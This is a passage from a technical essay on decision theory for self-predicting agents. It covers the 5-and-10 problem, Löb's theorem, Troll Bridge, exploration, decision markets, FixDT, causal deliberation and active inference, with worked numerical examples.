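We could define the value of an action the agent is certain it won't take as a limit. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a sequence of models that give every action some probability and approach the agent's actual beliefs. But different sequences can approach the same beliefs and produce different limits. Suppose an agent is certain that it and its twin will both cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each. The models then give mutual cooperation a probability that approaches 1. If they give the rest to both defecting, defecting is worth 1,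 so the agent cooperates. If they give the rest to the agent defecting alone, defecting is worth 3, so the agent defects.

### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it cares only about money. It knows its own program and the program of its world, which pays out whichever note the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

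Demski and Garrabrant explain why the agent takes the 5 if the search is long enough, although one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the 10. Let P be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent finds a proof in which x is 5 and y is 0, so it takes the 5.
2. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the 10, so the second half is true too. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false.
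4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much from the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

This theorem lets two FairBots cooperate, but here it costs the agent $5. The proof is valid and P is true, but the agent is wrong to treat P as information about what it would have got by taking the $10. The second half of P is true only because the agent does not take it.

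Which note the agent takes depends on the order in which it searches for proofs. If it tries the shortest proofs first and acts on the first one it finds, it takes the 10 in this simple world, because it is easy to prove what the agent gets for taking each note. But Demski and Garrabrant note that the misleading proofs can also be short, and that they hardly get longer as the world gets harder to predict. If we replace the world's program with a complicated one that does the same thing, the agent finds a misleading proof first.

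The same thing can happen with probabilities. Let p be the agent's probability of taking the 10, and suppose it believes the following:

P(take the 5 and get 5) = 1 − ε

P(take the 10 and get 0) = ε

Given these beliefs, the agent expects to get 0 from taking the 10, however small ε is, so it takes the 5. As ε shrinks to zero, its self-prediction becomes exactly right, and p = 0 is a fixed point. If the agent knew that taking the 10 yields 10, it would take the 10 at every p, and the only fixed point would be p = 1.

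So the agent stays at p = 0 only because it has a false belief about the 10. At the worse fixed point of the 4-or-3 problem, however, the agent is certain it will take B and believes that A would yield nothing, and that belief is true if the forecaster relies on the agent's certainty.

Judging the agent by how accurately it predicts its own choices doesn't expose the false belief. If it always takes the 5, its log loss on each choice is −ln(1 − ε), whether it thinks the 10 pays 0, 10 or a million.

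*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves a general version of this for agents that have to learn what rewards they get. For any world and any deterministic policies, however bad, there are beliefs that make each agent's policy look best to it and that nothing it observes will contradict. For example, each agent might believe that any departure from its policy would be a disaster. A causal agent can hold such a belief too, since it can be as wrong about an act's effects as an evidential agent is about what the act indicates.

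Agents that know their own payoffs have less room for this kind of error. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied repeated games in which players know their payoffs, see every move and treat the other players' choices as independent of their own. Such players can keep false beliefs about situations that never arise, but if their other beliefs agree with what they see, their play matches some Nash equilibrium.

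### Acting against one's own prediction

If an agent is never quite certain what it will do, because hardware can fail, then the conditional probabilities are defined, but this does not make them reasonable. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that nearly always turns left and knows that a cosmic ray could damage its circuits and send it right. The agent reasons that if it turned right, it would be insane, and much else would go wrong. It can therefore keep going left without having learned anything about the road on the right.

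Another approach is to have the agent search for a proof that it will not take one of the notes before it compares them. If it finds such a proof, it takes that note at once. Suppose it could prove "if I take the 10, I get 0". It can also prove "if I take the 10, I get 10", and together these imply that it doesn't take the 10. If its first search is long enough to reach this conclusion, it takes the 10 and makes the conclusion false. So as long as its axioms prove only true statements, there is no proof of "if I take the 10, I get 0", and the agent takes the 10 by default.

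A drawback of the rule is that the agent can never prove what it will do, even when the choice is obvious. The rule is also dangerous if the axioms are inconsistent. The agent can then prove anything, including that it will not do some terrible thing, and the rule makes it do that thing.

Demski and Garrabrant give a probabilistic version, in which an agent that is too sure it will take one action takes another. Suppose an agent that prefers the 10 takes the 5 whenever its probability of taking the 10 is above 0.99. A logical inductor's probability would settle extremely close to this threshold, as it does for sentences about their own probability. The agent would then take the 5 in about one of every hundred choices, and it could not predict which ones.

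### Exploring with a small probability

Deliberately taking each act now and then is called epsilon-exploration. If the agent takes the worse note 1% of the time, it averages

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 = 9.95,

so exploring costs it 0.05 a choice. In return, an agent that starts out convinced that the 10 is worthless takes it about once in a hundred choices, and finds that it pays 10. After that, its only fixed point is to take the 10 with probability 0.99.

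The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise, it could treat exploring as a separate case and conclude that taking the 10 yields 10 when it explores and nothing when it doesn't.

Even unpredictable exploration only shows the agent what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, interviewed by a perfect judge of character. A theft that happens only through rare random exploration might go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think a single lapse deserves punishment. An applicant who learned from this that stealing is worthwhile would become a thief, and the interviewer would notice.

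Exploration can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose an agent in the 4-or-3 problem expects to choose B and explores A 1% of the time. A forecaster that samples from the agent's action probabilities will forecast A only 1% of the time, so A yields 0.04 on average and the agent goes back to B. The agent's estimate of A is correct at its present fixed point, but it hasn't learned that A would yield nearly 4 if it chose A regularly.

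The average loss from exploring depends on how much worse the other act is. If it were worse by 1,000 instead of 5, an agent that explored 1% of the time would lose an average of 10 per choice.

Instead of exploring at a fixed rate, a Bayesian agent can explore only when it expects the information to be worth the risk. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that this often produces too little exploration to overcome a belief that an action would be disastrous. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that touching the 10 would cost it 1,000, and it has 100 choices left. If it is wrong, switching to the 10 would gain it 500 in total. A 1% chance of gaining 500 is worth 5 on average, but the expected loss is 990, so the agent never tries the 10, whether or not the danger is real.

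Under Thompson sampling, the agent instead picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if it were true. It would try the 10 about once in a hundred picks. Doing so corrects its mistaken belief if the danger is imaginary, but the agent loses 1,000 if the danger is real.

### Requiring sensible behaviour off the expected path

We could instead require the agent to have true beliefs about acts it doesn't take. This would remove the bad fixed point in the 5-and-10 problem, and the agent would lose nothing by exploring, but requiring it only restates the problem. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the right answer looks easy from outside because whoever writes down the problem has already described the world as a function of the agent's act, a function the agent can't observe.

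*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a condition from Catt and colleagues called "sensibly off-policy". The condition applies to an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead and assumes it will act as it predicts after that. Let V be the value the agent expects if its later actions follow its self-prediction, and V* the value it would expect if those actions were the best possible according to its own beliefs. The agent's optimality gap is V* − V.

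The condition requires that, from some time onwards, the expected gap after the act that makes it largest is at most (1 + α) times the expected gap after an act drawn from the agent's usual behaviour. α is a positive number below 1/γ − 1, where γ is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. If γ is 0.9, α must be below about 0.11.

This limit is there to make the gap shrink. Roughly, if the agent plans one step ahead and predicts itself well, its gap now is at most γ(1 + α) times its gap one step later. With α = 0.1, that factor is 0.99. Because the gap is bounded, applying the inequality over more steps forces it towards zero.

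Despite its name, the condition ensures only that the agent acts as well as its beliefs allow. It does not require true beliefs about untaken acts, because V and V* both depend on what the agent already believes. An agent convinced that the 10 always pays nothing, and that it will always take the 5, has a gap of zero after either act. It therefore meets the condition, even though it gets $5 less than it could on every choice.

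Even this condition is hard to guarantee. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* calls it technical and slightly unnatural, and says that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of strategies and environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* constructs a case in which an agent with a very general prior violates the condition, whatever fixed number of steps ahead it plans. An agent that plans further ahead as time goes on does not need the condition in order to converge (see "Building a self-predicting agent with a universal prior").

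### Troll Bridge

Suppose an agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. The forum post *Troll Bridge* analyses a version in which the agent gets 10 for crossing safely, 0 for staying and −10 if the bridge explodes. The agent goes through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest and takes the first act it can prove would bring the payoff it is considering. It reasons in Peano Arithmetic, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and that system is inconsistent.

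The agent reasons as follows. Suppose I cross and can prove that crossing brings −10. My program has me cross only if I have proved that crossing brings 10 or proved that it brings 0. Either result contradicts the −10, so arithmetic is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing brings −10. So if I can prove that crossing brings −10, it does. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing brings −10, so it does not cross. But if arithmetic is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the troll would not have blown up the bridge.

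Having the agent act against any proof of what it will do doesn't help here, because it would then cross if it proved that it wouldn't. It can prove this only if arithmetic is inconsistent, which is exactly when the troll strikes. If proving a statement no longer guaranteed that the agent believed it, the argument from Löb's theorem would fail. But then more careful reasoning could lead the agent to worse choices.

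The post *musings on exploration* describes a version of the troll bridge problem for agents that explore. Staying is worth 0.5, crossing safely 1, and being blown up 0. The troll destroys the bridge exactly when the agent crosses as an exploration step. An agent that never crosses deliberately sees an explosion every time it crosses to explore, and concludes that crossing is worth 0. So it stays, although it could cross safely if it did so deliberately.

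An agent that already crosses on purpose sees mostly safe crossings. If a share s of its crossings are deliberate, crossing is worth s on average, which beats staying when s is above 1/2. So crossing and staying are both self-sustaining habits. More exploring does not help the agent that stays, because it already has an accurate record of what happens when it explores. It wrongly assumes that a deliberate crossing would end the same way.

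*musings on exploration* argues that the troll is not a good objection to exploration in particular, because one could plausibly design a similar trap for almost any agent. That seems right about the troll, who has been told exactly which part of the agent to punish. But the security guard's interviewer could treat a lapse differently from a habit without any malice, so exploring an action would still have different consequences from adopting it even if there were no trolls.

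### When a market chooses the act

An agent could use a decision market to value its actions. Traders bet on how well each action would turn out, and the agent takes the action with the highest price. Suppose a contract on the 10 pays whatever reward the 10 brings. If the agent doesn't take the 10, the market cancels the contract and refunds everyone, since there is no reward to pay.

A trader can then keep the agent from taking the 10 at no cost to himself. He sells contracts on the 10 until their price falls to 4, while contracts on the 5 trade at 5. The agent takes the 5, so trades on the 10 are refunded and the blocker gets his stake back. A better-informed trader would gladly pay 4 for a contract that pays 10, and her buying would push the price up. But if she has less money than the blocker, the price stays below 5 and she gets only a refund. Neither trader gains or loses money, so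 the same thing can happen next time.

Markets normally correct errors because traders with false beliefs lose money to those with true ones. Here, traders can lose money this way only on contracts about the act the agent takes. A logical inductor has the same weakness if an agent uses its prices to choose, because no trader can profit from contracts that the market always cancels.

If the agent takes the 10 at random 1% of the time, the blocker loses 6 per contract each time it does, or 0.06 a choice on average. He will eventually run out of money unless he earns more elsewhere. Meanwhile, the agent averages 5.05 a choice when it could have had nearly 10.

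In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) accept that randomising can repair choices based on a logical inductor, but they don't think rationality should require it. They also object to judging such learners by regret, the usual standard, which compares an agent's rewards with those it would have had from other acts. An agent may have to lower its actual rewards to reduce its regret.

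### Making a claim pay for its test

Oesterheld and colleagues propose an alternative that does not use the rewards untaken acts would have brought. An agent faces a sequence of decisions. At each one, it chooses an act, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each containing a recommended act and a promised reward for that act. They call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

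- It does not overestimate: in the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- It has grounds for every rejection. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must test the hypothesis by doing what it recommends. Over those tests, the total of rewards minus promises must fall without limit.

In a 5-and-10 problem scaled so that the notes are worth 0.5 and 1, an agent might always take the 5 and estimate a reward of 0.5. The hypothesis "take the 10 and get 1" predicts a higher reward every time, so the agent has to test it. Each test yields exactly the predicted reward, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero and the agent has no grounds to keep rejecting it. The agent must therefore estimate 1 from some point on. Since it may not overestimate, its rewards must also average 1, which requires taking the 10 almost always.

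Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids its promise, up to its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the act, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to an unlimited amount over time, but the total paid to all hypotheses per round shrinks to zero. For example, hypothesis i could receive 1/(n × i²) in round n.

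Suppose the first hypothesis recommends the 5 and promises 0.5, and the second recommends the 10 and promises 1. By round 4 the second has received about 0.52, which is enough to outbid the first. It pays 0.52 and receives 1, and from the next round it can bid its full promise. A hypothesis that assigns a low value to the 10 can't stop this, because the auction doesn't allow bids against an act. It can only bid more for the 5, and if it bids 1 it loses 0.5 each time it wins.

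The agent tests hypotheses less often after they fail, so it doesn't lose reward to exploration at a fixed rate. With the allowance above, the agent's estimates exceed its rewards by an average of at most about 0.0016 per round over the first 10,000 rounds.

The theory also covers a problem in which no agent can correctly value both options beforehand and then take the better one. The first option pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 if it chooses the second. An agent that knew its choice would always see that the other option was better, and switch. In the auction, a hypothesis that promises 1 for the second option receives 0 whenever it wins, so the agent learns to take the 1/2 almost every time. When it does, the second option would have paid 1, but no hypothesis can earn anything from this.

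The auction also has no separate exploration step for a troll to punish, since every choice tests the winning hypothesis. A troll might still punish crossings that a poor hypothesis recommends, which fits the suspicion that almost any agent fails some version of Troll Bridge.

These guarantees hold only in the long run and only for an agent that ignores each decision's effects on later ones. The agent must also survive its tests, because if a hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward from a ruinous act, the agent has to try that act repeatedly. A reward scale from 0 to 1 cannot represent a loss that ends the sequence of decisions. Even a harmless test shows only the reward an act yields under present expectations, so a hypothesis that recommends A in the 4-or-3 problem can fail while the forecaster still expects B (see "Learning from experience which fixed points are available").

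## Choosing among the fixed points

In the 4-or-3 problem, an agent that is certain it will choose B gains nothing by trying A once, because the forecaster still expects B. To get 4, it has to change both its expectation and its action. If it knows how the forecaster responds to every self-prediction, it knows that expecting A or expecting B would prove correct, and that expecting A would yield 1 more. Whether the agent can use this knowledge depends on how it forms its self-prediction.

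### Picking the best of the correct beliefs

One option is to choose the belief directly, as *FixDT* does. Scott Garrabrant coined the name, which is short for "fixed-point decision theory". Demski credits the ideas mainly to Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, and introduces them with stories in which magic works only for believers. In the Harry Potter books, a traveller can pass through a wall to a hidden railway platform only if he believes he can. If he wants to reach the train, he should believe it, and his belief will then be true.

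An ordinary prior leaves no room for this choice, because it already says how likely the traveller is to get through. FixDT starts instead with a map b from probability distributions to probability distributions. If the agent were to adopt the distribution p, then b(p) is what it thinks would happen. An ordinary prior is the special case in which b returns the same distribution whatever p is. The agent must then satisfy two constraints:

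- The epistemic constraint: p must be a fixed point, so b(p) = p.
- The instrumental constraint: no other fixed point may have a higher expected utility.

Choosing a fixed point by preference is not wishful thinking, because the agent chooses only among beliefs that would each be correct if it held them. Wanting sunshine can't change a forecast of rain, because beliefs don't affect the weather and there is therefore only one fixed point.

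In the 4-or-3 problem, the fixed points of the causal response map are 0, 3/4 and 1, with payoffs of 3, 3 and 4. FixDT picks 1, so the agent expects A, chooses A and earns 4. It can't get stuck at B, because it has no current self-prediction to start from.

FixDT also avoids dividing by zero, since it compares the expected utilities of whole distributions and never conditions on an act. But b has to be right about self-predictions that the agent does not adopt. In the 5-and-10 problem, if b wrongly leaves out the fixed point at which the agent takes the $10, the agent takes the $5 and sees nothing that contradicts b (see "Learning from experience which fixed points are available").

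The agent can build b from pieces of partial knowledge. Suppose it believes that the baker will open with probability 0.75 and that there will be fresh bread exactly when he opens. One map changes the probability of opening to 0.75 and alters as little else as possible. Another removes the cases where he opens without fresh bread or stays closed with it. Any weighted average of these two maps enforces both beliefs at its fixed points, provided that p gives some probability to the baker opening with bread and some to his staying closed without it, a condition Demski doesn't mention. Averaging two ordinary priors, by contrast, usually gives a compromise that matches neither.

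### Making an act out of a belief

An agent that used FixDT only to choose its beliefs would still have to choose its actions, so it would make each decision twice. Demski removes the second decision by wiring each motor to the agent's belief about it, as in the belief-reading actuator described earlier, so that the belief "my arm will rise" raises the arm.

An agent like this doesn't need a list of possible acts, because its acts are whatever parts of the world respond to its probabilities. Demski compares typing with commanding an army, since the fingers react to what the writer expects them to type and the troops react to where the general expects them to go.

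If the motor copies p exactly, every p is a fixed point, so FixDT can pick any of them. Against a forecaster who forecasts A with probability p, the agent earns 4p² − 3p + 3 on average. This is highest at p = 1, so FixDT again chooses A. But if the motor sometimes jams and a coin then decides the action, the only fixed point is p = 1/2. FixDT must choose it, even though the agent then earns 2.5 on average, less than it would by always choosing B.

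A motor with a threshold doesn't have this weakness. Suppose it performs A if p is above 1/2 and B otherwise, and jams 2% of the time. Its fixed points are 0.01 and 0.99. These earn about 2.97 and 3.95, so FixDT picks 0.99.

The same rule can lead to cooperation. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, and suppose each player believes that the other's probability of cooperating will always equal its own, p. If the two players randomise independently, each expects

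2p² + 3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + p.

Both players choose p = 1 and get 2. Demski thinks this is little better than EDT, since EDT also cooperates if the players believe their choices are correlated. In both cases the agent needs a belief about the other player, and nobody has shown that agents would learn to hold it.

### Searching for the best fixed point

To satisfy the instrumental constraint, the agent has to compare all the fixed points, or at least know that it hasn't missed a better one. Applying b repeatedly isn't enough, because the process may never converge, or may converge to a worse fixed point. Demski accepts that conditions which guarantee convergence, such as requiring b to be a contraction, would often leave FixDT with nothing to choose between. Demski therefore assumes an exhaustive search or some other procedure that is guaranteed to find a fixed point.

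Such a search can take a lot of computation. Twenty copies of the 4-or-3 problem have 3²⁰ combinations of fixed points, or about 3.5 billion. If the copies don't affect one another, the agent can solve them one at a time. If the payoff in one depends on the forecasts in others, it may have to compare whole combinations.

There may also be no best fixed point. Suppose the motor copies p, and a predictor adds a bonus of 10 unless the agent is completely certain what it will do. The agent wants p as close to 1 as possible without being 1, and for any p it picks there is a better one. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, considers a similar predictor and rules it out, arguing that the laws of our world are very plausibly continuous and that no continuous physical system could respond to perfect certainty in this way. If b and the payoffs are continuous and there are finitely many acts and outcomes,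 a best fixed point exists.

The problem is harder if the forecaster responds to the map b, or to the agent's use of FixDT, as well as to p. For example, he might forecast B for any agent that chooses beliefs for their payoffs. The agent would then need a second map that describes how the world responds to b, and perhaps a third that describes how the world responds to the second. Demski leaves this regress as an open problem.

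### Deliberating from where one already is

Most of us start with some idea of what we will do and revise it as we think, rather than surveying every consistent belief before deciding. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied this process, and *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* traces his early discussion of it to a 1982 paper. Pacuit's *Models of Strategic Reasoning* quotes a passage in which Skyrms points out that evaluating one's options can produce information that changes their value. Skyrms holds that a deliberator should then use this information to recalculate, unless doing so takes too much effort.

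Arntzenius applies the idea to an example by Andy Egan. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He is 99% sure that he isn't one, so pressing has a causal expected value of 8.9. But he thinks that pressing would be evidence that he is one, strong enough to make him 90% sure. Once he is certain that he will press, the expected value of pressing is −89 and he regrets his decision. If he decides not to press, he becomes sure that he isn't a psychopath and regrets that decision too.

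Arntzenius holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He therefore has Johnny raise his probability of pressing gradually, and update his probability of being a psychopath as he goes. Johnny stops when pressing and not pressing are equally good. This happens when he is 1/11 sure that he is a psychopath and 10/99 sure, or about 10%, that he will press. (Arntzenius's own figures differ a little from these, apparently through slips in arithmetic.)

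The update rule compares each act's value with the status quo, the average value of the agent's current mixture of acts. It may raise the probability only of acts that are better than the status quo, and it must raise their total probability. In the 4-or-3 problem, the status quo is S = 4p² − 3p + 3, as given earlier.

Let a be the amount by which A's value exceeds S, and c the amount by which B's does, with 0 in place of any negative amount. One suitable rule is then

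new p = (p + a) / (1 + a + c).

From 0.7, the agent moves to 0.61, 0.46 and 0.30, and continues towards 0. From 0.8, it moves to 0.81 and 0.82, and rises slowly towards 1.

The rule's speed does not affect this outcome. Whenever p is between 0 and 3/4, B is the only act better than the status quo, so any permitted rule must raise B's probability. No step from below 3/4 can then carry the agent past it, and if the rule is continuous, p must fall to 0. An agent that starts at p = 1/2, with no idea what it will do, ends up with 3.

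*Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) has a similar example, in which the agent gets only half of what she could have got. A "nice demon" predicts which of two acts she will perform and, if the prediction is correct, rewards her with 1 for the first act or 2 for the second. She is certain that the demon is right, and she starts out 90% sure that she will choose the first act. A causal agent therefore values the first act at 0.9 and the second at 0.2, so deliberation makes her surer of the first and she gets 1. An evidential agent values the acts at 1 and 2 throughout, and chooses the second.

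Skyrms uses this case to prove that deliberation can't bring the two valuations together from every starting belief, provided the agent is coherent and her probabilities for the states given each act change continuously. The agent gives probability 0 to the demon being wrong. If that probability rose while she deliberated, a bettor could get a bet on the demon's error from her for nothing beforehand, then sell it back to her at a profit. So the evidential values stay at 1 and 2 until she decides. If she ends up certain of the first act, the second has a causal value of 0.

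The agent who ends up at B in the 4-or-3 problem may have chosen well given her beliefs, but that only partly excuses her. Hare and Hedden describe a party guest who is offered delicious hors d'oeuvres that, unknown to her, carry a lethal strain of botulism. Given her beliefs, she ought to eat them. But the guest lacks a fact about the food, whereas the agent may know every payoff and exactly how the forecaster works. The agent's low payoff comes from the belief she happened to start with.

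### Requiring the best equilibrium

Arntzenius calls it "a bit unfortunate" that an ideally rational person could end up in a worse equilibrium because of his starting point. He adds a requirement that such a person is always in an equilibrium at least as good as any other. In the 4-or-3 problem, the agent must then be certain of A. The step-by-step process now only shows that equilibria exist, and the agent has to search through them as it does under FixDT.

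The two theories still let an agent choose from different sets. Arntzenius allows only equilibria, in which no act has a better causal value than the status quo. In Newcomb's problem, the only equilibrium is certainty of taking both boxes, which earns £1,000 if the predictor is perfect. If the motor copies p, a FixDT agent can choose any p, so it chooses certainty of taking one box and gets £1,000,000.

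The added requirement is hard to justify by causal standards alone. At p = 0 in the 4-or-3 problem, A is the worse act for a causal agent because the agent takes the forecast as given. To see p = 1 as an improvement, it has to consider that a different self-prediction would have come with a different forecast. But if it can reason this way about forecasts, it is not obvious why it can't reason the same way about the contents of Newcomb's box.

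Philosophers also disagree about what the agent has decided when it stops at a mixture. For Arntzenius, the mixture is the agent's final degrees of belief about what it will do, so he evaluates those beliefs without specifying which act is rational. He admits that this is odd. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many of these cases the proposal relies on a wrong way of calculating expected utilities, and tentatively defends an alternative by Joyce. On Joyce's view, the agent deliberates in a similar way, but when it reaches equilibrium it may perform any act that then looks best. The man in Damascus could either stay or flee once he reached 0.55. The dispute doesn't affect the two better-known outcomes of the 4-or-3 problem, because the agent is certain of its act in both.

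With several agents, choosing the best equilibrium can go wrong. Suppose two friends who can't talk are choosing between two restaurants, and each has a different favourite. Each gets 2 if they meet at her favourite, 1 if they meet at the other's, and 0 if they don't meet. If each chooses the equilibrium that is best for her, each goes to her own favourite and both get 0.

Here it can help to let the starting probabilities determine the fixed point. If the friends begin with the same probabilities for what each of them will do, treat their choices as independent, and know each other's update rules, each can follow the other's deliberation. Arntzenius cites Skyrms's result that under these conditions the deliberational equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria, so if the friends' deliberation settles on one restaurant, they meet there. Arntzenius calls these assumptions strong, and it is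 hard to see how strangers would satisfy them.

### Treating a goal as a prediction

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and moves the body to make some of those predictions come true. In this theory, a goal is a belief that the brain holds with more confidence than the evidence supports. Like FixDT, the theory lets an agent's expectations control its movements, but it biases those expectations towards success.

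Suppose a runner thinks she has a 0.36 chance of winning a race next month if she trains and a 0.04 chance if she doesn't. If t is her probability of training, her probability of winning is

0.36t + 0.04(1 − t) = 0.04 + 0.32t.

She starts with t = 0.25, so she assigns winning a probability of 0.12. She then represents her goal by raising that probability to 0.28 and holding it there. If she keeps her beliefs about the effects of training, t must rise to 0.75 to make her beliefs consistent again. Her expectation controls whether she trains, so she becomes three times as likely to train.

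The 0.75 this method produces is arbitrary. If she cares only about winning, she should train for certain, but the method gives that answer only if she fixes the probability of winning at exactly 0.36. She could also fix it above 0.36, which no self-prediction supports. If she fixes it at 0.5, she can restore consistency only by changing some other belief, for instance by deciding that training works better than it does. That error can then spread to her other beliefs about training.

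She might go wrong even with 0.28. She could also restore consistency by leaving unchanged her probabilities of having trained given a win and given a loss. Her probability of training then rises only to about 0.34, and she comes to think training gives her a 62% chance of winning. So fixing the goal does not determine whether she will change her plans or her beliefs about the world.

In the 4-or-3 problem, an agent that held its expected payoff at 3.5 would need p to be about 0.89. This would move it away from certainty of B, but it would still choose B about one time in nine. If it held the payoff at 4, it would settle on A but would have to know in advance that 4 was the most it could get. If it held the payoff at 5, it would have to believe something false.

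### Biasing the report or the motor

*FixDT* considers adding the bias to the agent's reports. Demski's example is a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help cause them, and whose executives ask reporters to cut their honest figures by 10%. A small inaccuracy like this can be enough to escape a bad fixed point. Suppose the earlier newspaper, whose forecasts had fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, kept publishing 10% less than the frequency of runs it had just observed. The two higher fixed points would disappear. Even from 0.9, its forecast would fall and settle at 0.085, where the true chance of a run would be about 0.094.

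Demski objects that the published numbers are no longer really probabilities, because they lack the calibration that made probabilities worth using. Demski also objects that readers may notice the bias and add the 10% back. In the newspaper's case, they would then respond to the unbiased figure, and all three original fixed points would return. An agent's own biased beliefs have the same weakness whenever the forecaster knows about the bias.

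The bias could instead go into the motor. Suppose a motor in the 4-or-3 problem reads p and performs A with probability

p + 0.1(1 − p).

The only fixed point is then p = 1, so the agent can't settle on B. But whoever built the motor had to know that A was the better act to expect. Demski objects that the motor makes part of the decision, and that we might as well have it choose the best act given the agent's beliefs, which is ordinary decision theory.

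### Small forces in place of fixed goals

Belief webs, a framework from 2026, keep the idea that goals act on beliefs but do not fix the goal belief at any value. Each belief in a web is roughly consistent with its neighbours, though not necessarily with everything else the agent believes. Forces called "anchors" come from evidence and hold some beliefs in place, while forces called "drives" pull up the probabilities of the things the agent wants. The agent's beliefs settle when these forces balance.

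The runner's drive pushes up the probability she assigns to winning. Evidence anchors her estimate that training gives her a 0.36 chance of winning, but nothing anchors her probability of training, because whatever value she assigns becomes accurate. The drive therefore shifts the estimate slightly and pushes the probability of training to 1. If the anchor's pull grows in proportion to the estimate's distance from 0.36, and one drive holds the estimate at 0.37, a drive a hundred times weaker would hold it at 0.3601. The probability of training would still reach 1, only more slowly. In the limit as the drive's strength approaches zero, she trains for certain and her beliefs about training are accurate. The framework defines a fully rational agent by this limit.

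This answers both problems with fixing the goal belief, as long as the self-prediction is free to move. For people it often isn't. A runner who has skipped training for years has good evidence that she will skip it again, and a tiny drive won't overcome that evidence. The framework explains procrastination in this way. A person can know which act is best and still fail to do it because she doesn't expect to. The framework also suggests why a former alcoholic might build his identity around being sober and celebrate each milestone. These habits strengthen his expectation that he won't drink, which helps keep him from drinking.

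In the 4-or-3 problem, if the motor copies the forecast p, the expected payoff is 4p² − 3p + 3. The slope of this curve is 8p − 3, so a small drive to increase the payoff raises p when p is above 3/8 and lowers it when p is below 3/8. A causal deliberator moves towards A only when p is above 3/4, because it holds the forecast fixed while comparing the acts. An agent that starts at p = 1/2 therefore reaches A if the drive moves it, but B if it deliberates causally.

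| Rule | 4-or-3, starting at p = 0 | 4-or-3, starting at p = 1/2 | Newcomb's problem | Death in Damascus, probability of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixDT, motor copies p | A | A | one box | 0.525 |
| Causal deliberation | B | B | both boxes | 0.55 |
| Causal deliberation, best equilibrium required | A | A | both boxes | 0.55 |
| Small drive, motor copies p | B | A | one box | 0.525 |

(In all of these cases, the predictor knows p but not how any coin will land.)

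At p = 0 the drive keeps the agent at B, because the slope there is −3 and a slight increase in the probability of A lowers the expected payoff. With a forecaster who always matches the act, the payoff would be 3 + p, and the drive would lead the agent to A from any starting point. So small forces can move an agent away from a bad fixed point only if the expected payoff rises along the way.

Belief webs have no established way to jump from one equilibrium to a better, distant one. One tentative suggestion is for the agent to explore a hypothetical without letting its present beliefs interfere, then gradually shift probability towards the equilibrium it finds. At p = 0, the agent is certain of B, but it would have to work out what the forecaster would do if the agent were certain of A. An agent that can do this for one distant fixed point has already begun the search that FixDT requires, and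 it still has to know when to stop.

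## Choosing a whole policy and checking that the agent would keep it

The 4-or-3 problem has one choice and one forecast. Often an agent makes the same choice several times, or someone else holds a copy of its program, so one self-prediction covers several acts. The agent can then compare whole policies by their ex ante value and adopt the best. It can also consider one act at a time, taking its policy everywhere else as given, and keep the policy if changing any single act would bring no improvement. A policy that passes this test is a fixed point of the agent's single choices. The best policy usually passes, but the worst policy can pass too.

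### Two awakenings without memory

Suppose a sleep laboratory wakes a volunteer twice in one night and each time asks her to press one of two buttons, L or R. A drug makes her forget the first awakening, so she can't tell which one she is in, and she presses L with the same probability p both times. She gets 4 if she presses L twice, 3 if she presses R twice, and nothing if the presses differ. The ex ante value of her policy is

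V(p) = 4p² + 3(1 − p)²,

which is highest at p = 1.

Once awake, she may take the other press as given. L is then worth 4p and R is worth 3(1 − p), so she prefers R if p is below 3/7 and L if p is above it. The fixed points are 0, 3/7 and 1, with ex ante values of 3, 12/7 and 4. Since V(p) = 12/7 + 7(p − 3/7)², the middle fixed point is the worst possible policy.

To see how she can be content with the worst policy, suppose she raises p by a small amount ε. Her ex ante value changes by

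2ε × [4p − 3(1 − p)] + 7ε².

The bracket is the advantage of L over R at one awakening, and it counts twice because there are two awakenings. The last term arises because both presses change together, which she ignores when she takes the other press as given. At p = 3/7 the bracket is zero, so she sees no reason to change p, although raising or lowering it would help. At p = 0 the change is −6ε + 7ε², so she gains only if she raises the probability of L above 6/7.

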